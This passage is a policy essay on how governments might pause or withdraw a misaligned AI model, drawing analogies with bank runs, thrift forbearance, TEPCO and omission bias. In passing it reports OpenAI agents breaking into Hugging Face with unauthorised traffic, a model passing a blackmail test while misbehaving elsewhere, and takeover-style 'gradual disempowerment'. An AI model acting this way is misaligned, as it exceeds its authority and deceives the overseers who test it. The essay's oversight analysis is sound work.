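A dangerous model can make its provider insolvent if the people it harms can sue. Suppose a provider's assets exceed its debts by $100 billion and its model does $500 billion of damage. If the courts hold the provider liable for all of it, its debts will exceed its assets by $400 billion. The government could then take it over on the terms New Consensus proposes.

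Something like this happened to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down there after the March 2011 tsunami, and TEPCO faced huge compensation costs. It has been effectively state-owned since a 2012 bailout, as Particle.news' *Japan’s Nuclear Restart Edges Forward With Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Back Online* notes.

The obvious drawback is that the harm comes first. Until then the provider's accounts look healthy, because a 1% monthly chance of an enormous lawsuit does not count as a debt. Victims may also have reasons not to sue. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks Hugging Face is unlikely to sue because it has since agreed to be acquired by Nvidia. California did sue OpenAI over the attack in November, but a state's lawsuit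 may not lead to payments that make a company insolvent.

Compulsory insurance, which the same reader suggests, could make the financial trouble come sooner. An insurer that covered a 1% monthly chance of $500 billion in damage would need to charge at least $5 billion a month. A provider whose model earned $1 billion a month could not pay that, so it would have to withdraw the model or go bankrupt before anyone was hurt. But hardly any insurer could pay a $500 billion claim. If the policy covered only the first $20 billion, the fair price would fall to $200 million a month, and the provider could easily afford to carry on. Insurers would also have to estimate the risk, which is no easier for them than for regulators.

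### Government stakes in healthy companies

In 2026 American politicians also discussed taking shares in AI companies that had not failed. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic was not taking part.

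By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, describes this as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and who should share in the profits. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that he cited the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and said that stake had made about $60 billion. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

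A 5% stake would not give the government the power to pause a model, because the other owners could outvote it. The Intel stake doesn't offer much control either, since the government took no board seat when it acquired the shares in 2025 and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Sanders's proposed fund would own half of each large AI company, which might be enough to stop a model if the shares carried votes and the fund's managers had instructions to use them that way.

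A small stake could even make a pause less likely, because it would give the government a financial reason to hesitate without adding to its power to act. Suppose the government owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion. If ordering the company to withdraw its main model cut the company's value by a fifth, the public would lose $10 billion on paper. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the plan raised questions about this kind of regulatory conflict.

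The government can gain the power to pause an AI provider's work without taking a large stake. In 2025 the US government took a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, including the closure of some plants. A golden share in an AI provider could cover decisions to release or restart a model, though the US Steel share exists largely to keep operations running.

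### Pausing by order

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that owning the most advanced AI is different from controlling it. It predicts that the US government will increase its control gradually, through measures such as placing officials inside companies, approving their executives or licensing their training runs. It describes full nationalisation as a last resort, because these measures would probably satisfy the government at much lower cost.

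In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in response. The simplest is a temporary rule requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would have none left to train more capable models but could keep earning money.

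This would pause development and leave existing models in service. That makes sense for the AI Futures Project, which worries mainly about future systems that could automate AI research. It would be a poor response to a misaligned model already in service, because the provider could end up using all its chips to run that model for customers. The Project acknowledges that slowing down is sometimes not enough, and says that a company that catches a model doing something obviously misaligned should withdraw it until good safeguards are in place. It expects a limit on risk to encourage this.

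| Proposal | What sets it off | Could it stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| New Consensus's public institute | Insolvency | The new managers could, but their instructions are to keep the service running |
| Ramzanali's shares in return for relief | A financial crash | Only if the shares brought control |
| OpenAI's 5% offer | An agreement with the company | No |
| Sanders's fund | An act of Congress | Possibly, with votes and a mandate to use them for safety |
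| AI Futures Project's first option | A government order | It would stop training but leave existing models in service |
| AI Futures Project's limit on risk | Assessors' estimates | Yes, if the assessors were right and the government enforced the limit |

### What ownership does to the owner

In theory, a government should be a more careful owner than private shareholders. Take again the provider worth $100 billion, with a 1% monthly chance of doing $500 billion of damage and a model that earns $1 billion a month in profit. The shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion a month, which the profit just covers. The government answers to the people who would bear the other $400 billion of damage. If it compares $5 billion a month of expected harm with $1 billion of profit, it should stop the model.

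The difficulty is that some ministry would see the profit in its accounts every month, while nobody's accounts would show the expected harm. Japan's experience with TEPCO suggests how a government might respond. The company also owns the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, where all seven reactors stood idle after the Fukushima accident. TEPCO expected a restart to improve its profitability by about 100 billion yen a year, according to Adnkronos' *Biz Uncertainty to Remain at TEPCO after Possible N-Plant Restart* (2025). The central government asked the governor of Niigata, the prefecture where the plant stands, to approve the restart. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it did so to secure a stable electricity supply and revive TEPCO's business.

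The government might have asked for the restart even if it had owned none of the company. It promotes nuclear power generally, as the governor pointed out when announcing his decision, and the plant would supply a lot of electricity. Still, the restart it asked for would help a company it had rescued.

Its ownership did not get the plant running quickly. In December 2017 the nuclear regulator permitted two of the reactors to restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. In 2021 the regulator barred the plant from operating because its protection against terrorist attack was inadequate, and TEPCO took two years to fix this, according to *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Resumes Commercial Operation* (2026). The prefecture also had to agree, and a survey found its residents divided. TEPCO said it would contribute about 100 billion yen to the prefecture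 over a decade, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*.

The first reactor restarted on 21 January 2026, after nearly 14 years. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026) reports that an alarm had failed in a test shortly beforehand, and that TEPCO had to halt the reactor soon after starting it. Commercial operation began in April.

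This suggests that a state-owned company can keep a profitable machine switched off for years if outsiders can refuse a restart, as a regulator and a prefecture could in Japan. It doesn't show that the restart was unsafe. New Consensus would put scientists, government appointees and employees on its institute's board, but that board would also have to balance the institute's budget, so it would not be equivalent to an outside regulator.

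### If the government wants the model

A government may also be reluctant to pause a model it considers valuable. In November 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises the US Congress on China was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability", according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. Officials who took over a leading provider would have much of what that programme was meant to build. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already fallen out because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude.

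The legal basis could add to the problem. To use the Defense Production Act, the government would have to argue that the provider's computers and models are essential to national defence. That would be awkward to argue in court while keeping the model switched off.

Rivalry with China also limits how long a pause could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so the group thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Suppose engineers have a 10% chance each month of repairing a misaligned model. They would succeed within a year with probability

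1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

At 5% a month, the probability is only 46%. A government determined to stay ahead would then face slightly worse than even odds of having to either give up its lead or use an unrepaired model.

The risk of losing the American lead applies to a pause of the whole American industry. If the government stopped only one provider, the others could preserve the lead, which should make the pause easier to accept. But the stopped provider's investors would see rivals taking its customers every month, which would give them a reason to want the pause to end. If the government were the main investor, it would feel that pressure too.

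The US government can put safety ahead of capability for a while, as it did with Fable. But *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will not choose to slow the development of the most advanced AI without an international agreement that includes China. The Fable case is compatible with that prediction because it involved a single model with a fault that engineers could address quickly.

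### A company that closes itself

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, another online essay, proposes that one of the leading companies close voluntarily and announce that nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. The essay argues that this would probably not end the race by itself, but that politicians and rivals would take the danger more seriously if a company gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because of it. Alternatively, the company could stop building models and spend all its remaining money on safety research and on persuading others to coordinate.

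Unlike a takeover, this could happen while the company was still rich. The company would also know more about its model than any regulator. But according to the essay, there is only a minimal chance that any company will do it. Readers also object that shareholders might resist and that a less careful rival could advertise a new safety method and take the customers.

The objection most relevant to a takeover is that closing the company might not stop the model. One reader expects the US government to demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds, and give them to a rival or to a programme of its own. Another thinks there is perhaps an even chance that it wouldn't. If the first reader is right, a company that closed out of caution could end up supplying its model to people less worried about it. The company could delete the weights before closing, but New Consensus's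 preservation orders would forbid this if the company were failing.

### Why officials left their plans unused in 2023

The events of March 2023 suggest that even a government that had solved all these problems and had a takeover plan ready might not use it. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a living will the year before, with several options for winding it up. The Swiss regulator had called Credit Suisse's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". American officials instead guaranteed deposits and offered emergency loans to the rest of the banking system. The Swiss central bank supplied $108 billion to support the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, and the government offered to cover $10 billion of UBS's losses.

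Zhang argues that American officials could not tell whether they faced one bad bank or the start of a general panic. Over 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, which was unusual, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Resolution deals with one firm at a time, so it would not have calmed a general panic. Nobody had ever used the new resolution powers on a large firm, whereas bailouts had worked before. A mistake could have put millions of people out of work.

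Officials would have a similar doubt about a misaligned model. If they suspected that rival models had the same fault, taking over one provider would not remove the danger, and it might frighten the other providers' customers.

American authorities took control of Silicon Valley Bank but refused to make its uninsured depositors bear losses. If a government took over an AI provider, the equivalent of those losses would be the disruption from switching off the model. The government might therefore find it fairly easy to replace the provider's managers and much harder to go through with the pause. Without the pause, the public would own a company that was still running a dangerous model.

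Zhang suggests giving officials practice by lowering the threshold for the resolution rules, which now cover financial firms with more than $250 billion in assets, to perhaps $25 billion. Officials could then use their powers on firms whose failure would be disruptive but not disastrous. Experience can make a crisis response much faster. The Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes during the 2008 crisis, but it launched 13 in two months in 2020, when it could copy the earlier ones.

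An AI regulator could practise on less important models. Providers regularly retire old models, and the regulator could use a retirement as a drill, giving a few volunteer customers a day's notice and recording which of them switched and how long it took. It could do this without waiting for a bankruptcy or buying any shares.

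## Whether bank rescues remove the danger they are meant to remove

American officials guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in March 2023 to stop a panic, and guarantees are good at that. But a failing bank can be dangerous because its depositors may run, because it may be insolvent, and because its managers may habitually take large risks. A rescue can end a run and, with enough money, make an insolvent bank solvent, but it does little about the risk-taking and may encourage it. So the argument that a rescue keeps a dangerous AI model running rests on the premise that a failing bank is dangerous because it is short of money, which is only partly true.

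### How a promise can stop a run

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation of bank runs. In its model, a bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but invests the money in projects that pay well only if they aren't interrupted. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones, and the bank can't check whether someone who asks for money needs it.

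Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests in projects that double the money after two years but return only the original amount if stopped after one. It expects 20 people to need their money after one year and promises them $1.25 each. It pays out $25 and leaves $75 invested, which grows to $150, so the 80 people who wait get about $1.88 each. The arrangement insures people against needing money early, since anyone who invested alone and stopped after a year would get back only $1.

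Now suppose each depositor expects all the others to withdraw after one year. If the bank stops every project, it can raise $100, which is enough to pay 80 people, and the last 20 get nothing. Anyone who waits will also get nothing, so everyone rushes to withdraw. With these numbers, a depositor who can wait should still join the rush if more than 60 people are going to withdraw. The run destroys the profits from the bank's investments even though those investments were sound. Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything people notice could set off a run, including trouble at another bank or even sunspots.

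One defence is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after 20 withdrawals. Depositors who can wait then know that $75 will stay invested, so they have no reason to hurry. But if 30 people turn out to need their money, 10 of them must go without. A government guarantee avoids this problem. Once depositors believe the government will pay them whatever happens, those who can wait do so. If the number of early withdrawals is predictable, the bank can meet them all and the government never has to pay. A private insurer would need large reserves to make the same promise believable, whereas a government can raise taxes.

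Guaranteeing deposits can cost a government nothing when the only problem is that depositors expect a run. But if a car's brakes fail in wet weather, promising to compensate everyone who crashes won't make the car stop sooner, and drivers who feel protected may drive it more. Similarly, a government that guaranteed customers against harm from a misaligned model would have to pay whenever the model did harm, and more customers would probably keep using it.

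A guarantee could still help the provider's finances. Diamond and Dybvig point out that any firm can suffer something like a run if it pays for long-lived assets with short-term loans, because each lender may refuse to renew if it expects the others to refuse. An AI provider that had financed its data centres this way might face such a run after a false rumour that its model was misaligned. A guarantee would calm the lenders while engineers tested the model, but it would calm them just as well if the rumour were true.

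### Bagehot's rule

A guarantee can also keep an insolvent bank open, so officials need a way to tell which banks are merely illiquid. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, proposed one in his 1873 book *Lombard Street*. As the economist Mehrling states the rule, a central bank in a crisis should lend generously, charge a high interest rate, and accept only security that would be sound in ordinary conditions. Another economist, Humphrey, says the aim is to help sound banks that are temporarily short of cash, and that ideally announcing the policy would be enough to end the panic.

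The high rate gives banks that can find cash elsewhere a reason to do so. The illiquid bank in the opening example needed 20 in cash and had 90 in good loans, so it could easily offer security. A bank whose loans have gone bad has less to offer and will eventually run out of acceptable security. The central bank therefore only has to value the security it receives, rather than the whole bank, in the middle of a crisis.

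The rule separates the two kinds of bank imperfectly. An insolvent bank with assets of 90 and debts of 92 may still own 60 in excellent loans and could borrow against them for some time. If it uses the cash to pay the depositors who leave first, those who stay are left with claims on the worse loans. Because panic has pushed down the price of almost everything, the central bank must also guess what the collateral would be worth in normal times.

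Critics of the rule fear moral hazard, but the historical evidence is somewhat reassuring. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found that the Bank of England reduced its exposure to default as it extended its crisis lending in the mid-19th century. They think the Bank charged a high rate to stop banks from relying on the safety it provided without paying for it.

A central bank can take a bank's good loans as security and be repaid from them if the bank fails, because the loans keep most of their value. An AI provider has nothing comparable to offer. The closest equivalent is its test results, which would lose their value as soon as the model turned out to be misaligned.

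### Closing insolvent lenders late

Emergency loans cannot cure insolvency, because the bank has to repay them. Someone must either cover the loss or close the bank. For much of the 1980s, American officials did neither for hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations (thrifts), which took deposits and lent mainly for home mortgages.

The thrifts had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the thrifts' insurance fund held only $6.3 billion.

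The thrifts' regulator chose forbearance, giving troubled thrifts more time. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the regulator did this either because it thought the thrifts could recover or because it wanted to put off spending the fund's reserves. The regulator cut the capital thrifts had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 3%, and let them spread some losses over ten years and count the part not yet deducted as an asset. Meanwhile, Congress allowed them to make much riskier loans, including loans to property developers for a project's full appraised value.

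*How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) explains why this was dangerous. For example, a lender with assets of 90 and insured deposits of 92 might be able to make a bet with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 14. The bet loses 2 on average, so anyone who had to bear the losses would refuse it. But if the lender wins, its assets rise to 100 and its owners have equity of 8. If it loses, its assets fall to 76 and the deposit insurer must cover 16. The owners have nothing to lose and an expected gain of 4, while the insurer's expected loss rises from 2 to 8.

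The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Comparing that total with $25 billion exaggerates the cost of delay, because many of the thrifts that failed later were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) made a fairer comparison in *The Cost of Forbearance During the Thrift Crisis* (1991). The study covered 1,130 failed thrifts, which had been insolvent for an average of 38 months before the government dealt with them, according to *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study. The failures cost $127 billion in 1990 dollars. The CBO estimated that dealing with each thrift when it first became insolvent would have cost $61 billion in total, so delay accounted for the other $66 billion.

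A study of failed thrifts leaves out those that forbearance saved, but allowing for them reduced the CBO's estimate by only $1.5 billion. About 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some point in the 1980s were solvent again in 1991, and the CBO expected 70% of them to fail eventually.

Other economists disagreed. Kane and Yu describe a study by Benston and Carhill which found that forbearance between 1985 and 1989 had saved taxpayers money, largely because many troubled thrifts did not gamble. Using the same financial reports, Kane and Yu concluded that forbearance had been costly overall. They raised the estimated cost by charging a 20% annual return on the capital the insurer was in effect supplying, because the insurer carried the losses while private owners kept most of the gains when a thrift recovered. That reasoning seems fair, though the 20% rate is an assumption.

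Kane and Yu also found that waiting up to a year to deal with an insolvent thrift would have saved money about as often as it lost money, not counting some of the wider costs. Waiting longer was the expensive mistake. This supports giving officials a deadline for repairing a dangerous model and holding them to it.

Forbearance also worked better when regulators kept control. During the same period, the FDIC gave some mutual savings banks extra time but restricted their growth, and it had the money to close those that failed. Their later failures cost far less. This is the FDIC's account of its own success, but the national commission also judged that the FDIC's policy worked better.

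### Keeping failing borrowers alive in Japan

Public money does not always cure insolvency either, because a government may supply too little. Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land prices later halved. Many companies could no longer repay their banks, but the banks lent to them anyway, a practice Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) studied in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*.

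Banks had a strong reason to pretend that struggling borrowers would recover. A bank usually had to set aside 70% of a loan's value if it classified the loan as at risk, but at most 15% if it renegotiated the loan on easier terms. On a loan of 100, it could therefore report 55 less in reserves by renegotiating. Banks close to their minimum capital needed the difference, and regulators rarely objected.

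Caballero and colleagues could not see which loans were subsidised, so they inferred this from interest payments. They calculated the least interest each company could plausibly have paid on the best terms available to any borrower, and called a company a "zombie" if it paid less. Their data covered between 1,844 and 2,506 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. Zombies made up 5% to 15% of companies until 1993 and about 30% in the early 2000s, though they held only about 15% of all companies' assets.

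The zombies also hurt healthy competitors by keeping workers and customers who would otherwise have moved to better companies. In industries with more zombies, healthy companies invested less. Caballero and colleagues estimate that over ten years a typical healthy wholesaler lost investment equal to 43% of its capital, or 17% on their most cautious calculation. The effect on investment remained when they allowed for conditions in each industry in each year, which matters because an industry in decline would have both more zombies and less investment. The effect on employment was less certain.

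Peek and Chakraborty object in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* that some of these companies had sound businesses but were short of money, so lending to them was not necessarily a waste. That may well be true of some, and Bagehot's rule is meant to solve the same problem of telling such companies from failing ones. The Japanese government eventually put public capital into the banks in the late 1990s, but Caballero and colleagues judge that it was not enough to remove the banks' reason for supporting zombies.

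Forbearance towards an AI provider could hurt its competitors in a similar way. If a misaligned model stays in service, it keeps customers who might have moved to a safer rival, and the rival has less revenue to buy computers. The regulator may have left the model in service because no rival could replace it, and that decision would make a replacement less likely to emerge. Competitors might also copy the less careful provider, as American banks did in the 1980s when they imitated some of the thrifts' lax lending to avoid losing customers to them.

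### Riskier lending after a rescue

The American rescue of 2008 gave banks capital, and the banks that qualified for it took more risk afterwards. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks approved for the government's main capital scheme with similar banks whose applications failed. This was a better test than comparing rescued banks with all others, because every bank in the comparison had wanted the money.

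| Change at approved banks, relative to unsuccessful applicants | |
|---|---|
| Approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest yield on loans, a sign of riskier borrowers | Up 23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | Up 6.8% |
| Holdings of lower-risk securities | Down 11.2% |
| Ratio of capital to assets | Up 13.6% |
| Risk of default | Up 21.4% |

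The approved banks had more capital to absorb losses but were still more likely to default, because their assets had become so much riskier. Regulators could easily miss the added risk. Suppose a bank stops lending $300,000 to households that earn $150,000 and starts lending the same amount to households that earn $60,000. Both loans are mortgages, so a capital rule based only on the type of asset treats them alike. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that most of the extra risk was of this kind and did not show up in the regulatory ratios.

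The government did not choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by matching banks on their financial condition and by using political connections to predict which banks would win approval. The results hardly changed, but neither method can exclude every hidden difference between the approved banks and the others.

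Duchin and Sosyura also found that banks that won approval but never received the money increased their risk by about as much as the banks that did receive it. Extra cash therefore can't be the main explanation. They think moral hazard probably contributed, because approval was a sign that the government was likely to protect a bank again. Similarly, Diamond and Dybvig warned in 1983 that if banks expect a rescue whenever many of them fail together, each has a reason to take the same risks as the others.

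### Which danger a misaligned model resembles

| Danger at a bank | What a rescue can do about it | Closest counterpart at an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Run | End it, sometimes without spending anything | Lenders refuse to renew the provider's loans |
| Insolvency | Cure it, if the money is sufficient and arrives early | The provider owes more than it owns |
| Risk-taking | Little directly, and it may make it worse | A misaligned model in service |

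The contrast between banks and AI providers therefore holds for runs and insolvency, where money can remove a bank's danger but would not change a model's behaviour. It is much weaker for risk-taking, because a reckless bank is dangerous for how it behaves, and it can keep behaving that way with plenty of capital. The danger can also be hard to see in both banks and models. The approved banks looked safer on the ratios regulators watched, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail test while still misbehaving in less familiar situations.

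This makes the bank precedent weaker support for rescuing an AI provider, but it doesn't weaken the argument against such a rescue, because that argument doesn't depend on bank rescues working well.

A rescue can lead a bank to take more risk. Rescuing an AI provider would not make its model misaligned, but it could make the people who run the provider more careless about testing the model or arranging a fallback. Some banks changed their behaviour without receiving any money, which suggests that this carelessness could begin as soon as a provider learned that officials considered it indispensable.

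Governments can also discourage risk-taking by holding bankers responsible for the results. Diamond and Dybvig note that deposit insurance can protect depositors while still punishing a failed bank's owners, directors and officers. Similar penalties might make an AI provider's managers more careful, but they would not change the aims of a model already in use.

The harm from bad lending is also mostly financial, so a government can repay depositors in full even after a disaster on the scale of the thrift crisis, but it could not compensate people killed by a misaligned model. The model is easier to deal with in one respect, though, because a provider that controls the computers running it can withdraw it within hours, whereas a reckless bank's loans stay on its books for years after regulators replace its managers.

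## Who has to act, and how much time they have

A provider can withdraw a dangerous model within hours, but only after someone decides that it should. If nobody intervenes, a bank that cannot pay its depositors soon closes, while a dangerous model keeps running. The people who would have to stop the model may also get no clear signal that time is short.

### If nobody acts

On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices were falling before the House announced the result, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). As the noes pulled ahead, a Democratic leader circled the chamber repeating "The market is falling". The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 778 points that day. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker, said that the crisis had not gone away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House rejects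 historic rescue as markets take a record dive*.

Members who voted no mostly cited public opposition to a bailout. They could see the effect of their vote the same day. The Senate passed a revised bill by 74 votes to 25 on 1 October (ThinkAdvisor, *House Passes Rescue Plan*, 2008), and the House passed it two days later by 263 to 171. The Washington Times (2008) reported that members who changed sides said they wanted to protect taxpayers' investments and mortgages.

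If the House had instead rejected a bill to withdraw a misaligned model, customers' software would have kept working that afternoon, and share prices might have risen. The bill's supporters would have had to bring it back without any new event to help them.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the AI side of this contrast, where a system currently runs until a regulator or operator orders it to stop. The comparison with banks is an inference from how the two kinds of firm work, and there are exceptions on both sides.

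| | If nobody acts |
|---|---|
| A bank whose depositors are leaving | It runs out of cash and closes |
| An insolvent bank whose depositors stay | It can remain open for years |
| An AI provider that has run out of money | Its models stop, unless a new owner runs them |
| A solvent provider with a misaligned model | The model stays in service |

The closest parallel to a misaligned model in service is an insolvent bank whose depositors stay. Either can keep operating if the authorities do nothing, as insolvent thrifts did in the 1980s. In 1991 Congress gave bank regulators a deadline. Under the current rules, described in the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, they must generally close a bank within 90 days of its becoming "critically undercapitalized", meaning that its tangible equity has fallen to 2% of its assets or less. The countdown therefore starts while the bank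 is still solvent.

### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than the same harm from action. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. The bias was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

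Officials deciding about a model may still be prone to omission bias, because they think about how others will judge them. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a study of vaccination, found that parents with a stronger omission bias were more reluctant to vaccinate because they expected to be more to blame for any side effects. An official who withdraws a model is in a similar position. If hospitals cancel operations the next day, everyone will know whose order caused it. If the official waits and the model does harm, people can blame the provider, the model or bad luck.

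*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay written after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, adds that a successful shutdown prevents the disaster that would have shown it was needed. If NASA had delayed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, there would have been no explosion to prove the delay right. The essay predicts that decision-makers will keep waiting for one more analysis until they face an emergency.

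One reader argues that the board failed because it had no good reason for the dismissal, and that people would accept a shutdown with a good reason behind it. The withdrawal of Fable gives this argument some support, since officials acted within a day of hearing about the jailbreak. But the model was so new that stopping it did customers little harm.

People sometimes fail to stop something harmful even when stopping it takes almost no effort. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

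In the Open Markets Institute's account, officials overcame omission bias in 2008 and bailed out one firm after another because they feared that inaction would wreck the economy. The House first voted against the bailout, but falling share prices made the harm of inaction obvious. Anyone trying to stop a dangerous model would probably not have such a clear warning, and withdrawing the model might itself make share prices fall.

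### Two days at Silicon Valley Bank

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities and intended to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve. California regulators closed the bank on Friday. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* notes that the run took hours, while runs in 2008 took days.

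The bank's problems had built up much more slowly. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. The Federal Reserve later judged that its approach had been "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering further evidence.

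The Swiss authorities had a similar experience with Credit Suisse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. In both countries, customers' and investors' loss of confidence did more than the supervisors' evidence to finally force a decision.

Bank regulators have procedures fast enough to deal with a run once it begins. The FDIC generally takes up to 90 days from the first warning to find a buyer for a bank that is short of capital and close it, but it moves much faster when depositors are leaving. In April 2025 the agency refocused its planning for large banks on the information it would need to sell one over a weekend or run it briefly while seeking a buyer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution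 Planning for Large Banks* (2026).

A weekend helps officials deal with a failing bank because stock markets are closed and most large payments wait until Monday. Hospitals and online shops that rely on an AI model need it on weekends too, so officials would have no natural break in which to replace it.

### Why users don't run from a dangerous model

Depositors who leave a failing bank late may lose money, so even a mild suspicion is a reason to withdraw, and each withdrawal is a warning to others. Users of a misaligned model may have no such reason to leave, because the model can do their work well while pursuing other aims. Dahlgren points out in *Just switch it off* that users must first realise the model is dangerous, which is difficult if it appears safe.

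Even a customer who knows about the danger may stay, because leaving doesn't let it escape the model's harm the way withdrawing money lets a depositor escape a bank's losses. In the earlier example, the model has a 1% monthly chance of doing $500 billion of harm. A company that would bear 0.01% of any loss therefore has an expected loss of $500,000 a month. Spending $1 million to switch models would be worthwhile if that removed the exposure and the company expected the danger to last more than two months. But the dangerous model would still be serving everyone else, so the company would remain exposed to nearly the same risk.

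Customers have a reason to leave when a fault hurts them directly. A company whose AI agent deletes its files will probably stop using that agent and tell others. Public embarrassment can also make a provider act quickly. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because anyone could read the racist messages it was posting. The harder cases are faults that users can't see or that mainly harm other people.

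A false rumour is less likely to close a sound AI provider than a sound bank, because AI providers don't face runs. But someone other than the users then has to notice when a provider is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent years gathering evidence before a run by depositors brought the bank down in two days. Supervisors of an AI provider could go on gathering evidence for much longer, because no run would interrupt them.

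### When an AI system does harm quickly

Before anyone can withdraw a dangerous model, somebody has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. These steps can take far longer than the withdrawal. Fable was withdrawn less than five hours after the government's letter arrived, but in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

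If recognising a problem takes two months and withdrawing the model takes five hours, a faster off switch would shorten the total by less than 1%. Better monitoring and agreeing in advance which findings should trigger a withdrawal could save weeks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish how long they take to build each new model and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and one team needs six months to check each. After two years the company will have built six models and the team will have checked four. They would treat such a gap as a warning that unresolved findings may be piling up, but they would not treat a small gap as proof of safety, because the speed of a review doesn't show how good it is.

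Even stopping a model quickly may not end the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach and stop those parts without creating a greater hazard. Perez points out that other software may continue to carry out a model's earlier instructions after the provider stops it, and that stopping the model doesn't reverse payments it has already made. Bank regulators have somewhat better tools for reversing past transactions. The FDIC can cancel certain fraudulent transfers that a failed bank's debtors made within the previous five years.

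### When the harm is slow

Harm from AI could also build up over years, with no attack or accident for anyone to respond to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. In this view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to look after them. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI profits, for instance, would depend less on its citizens' work and cooperation.

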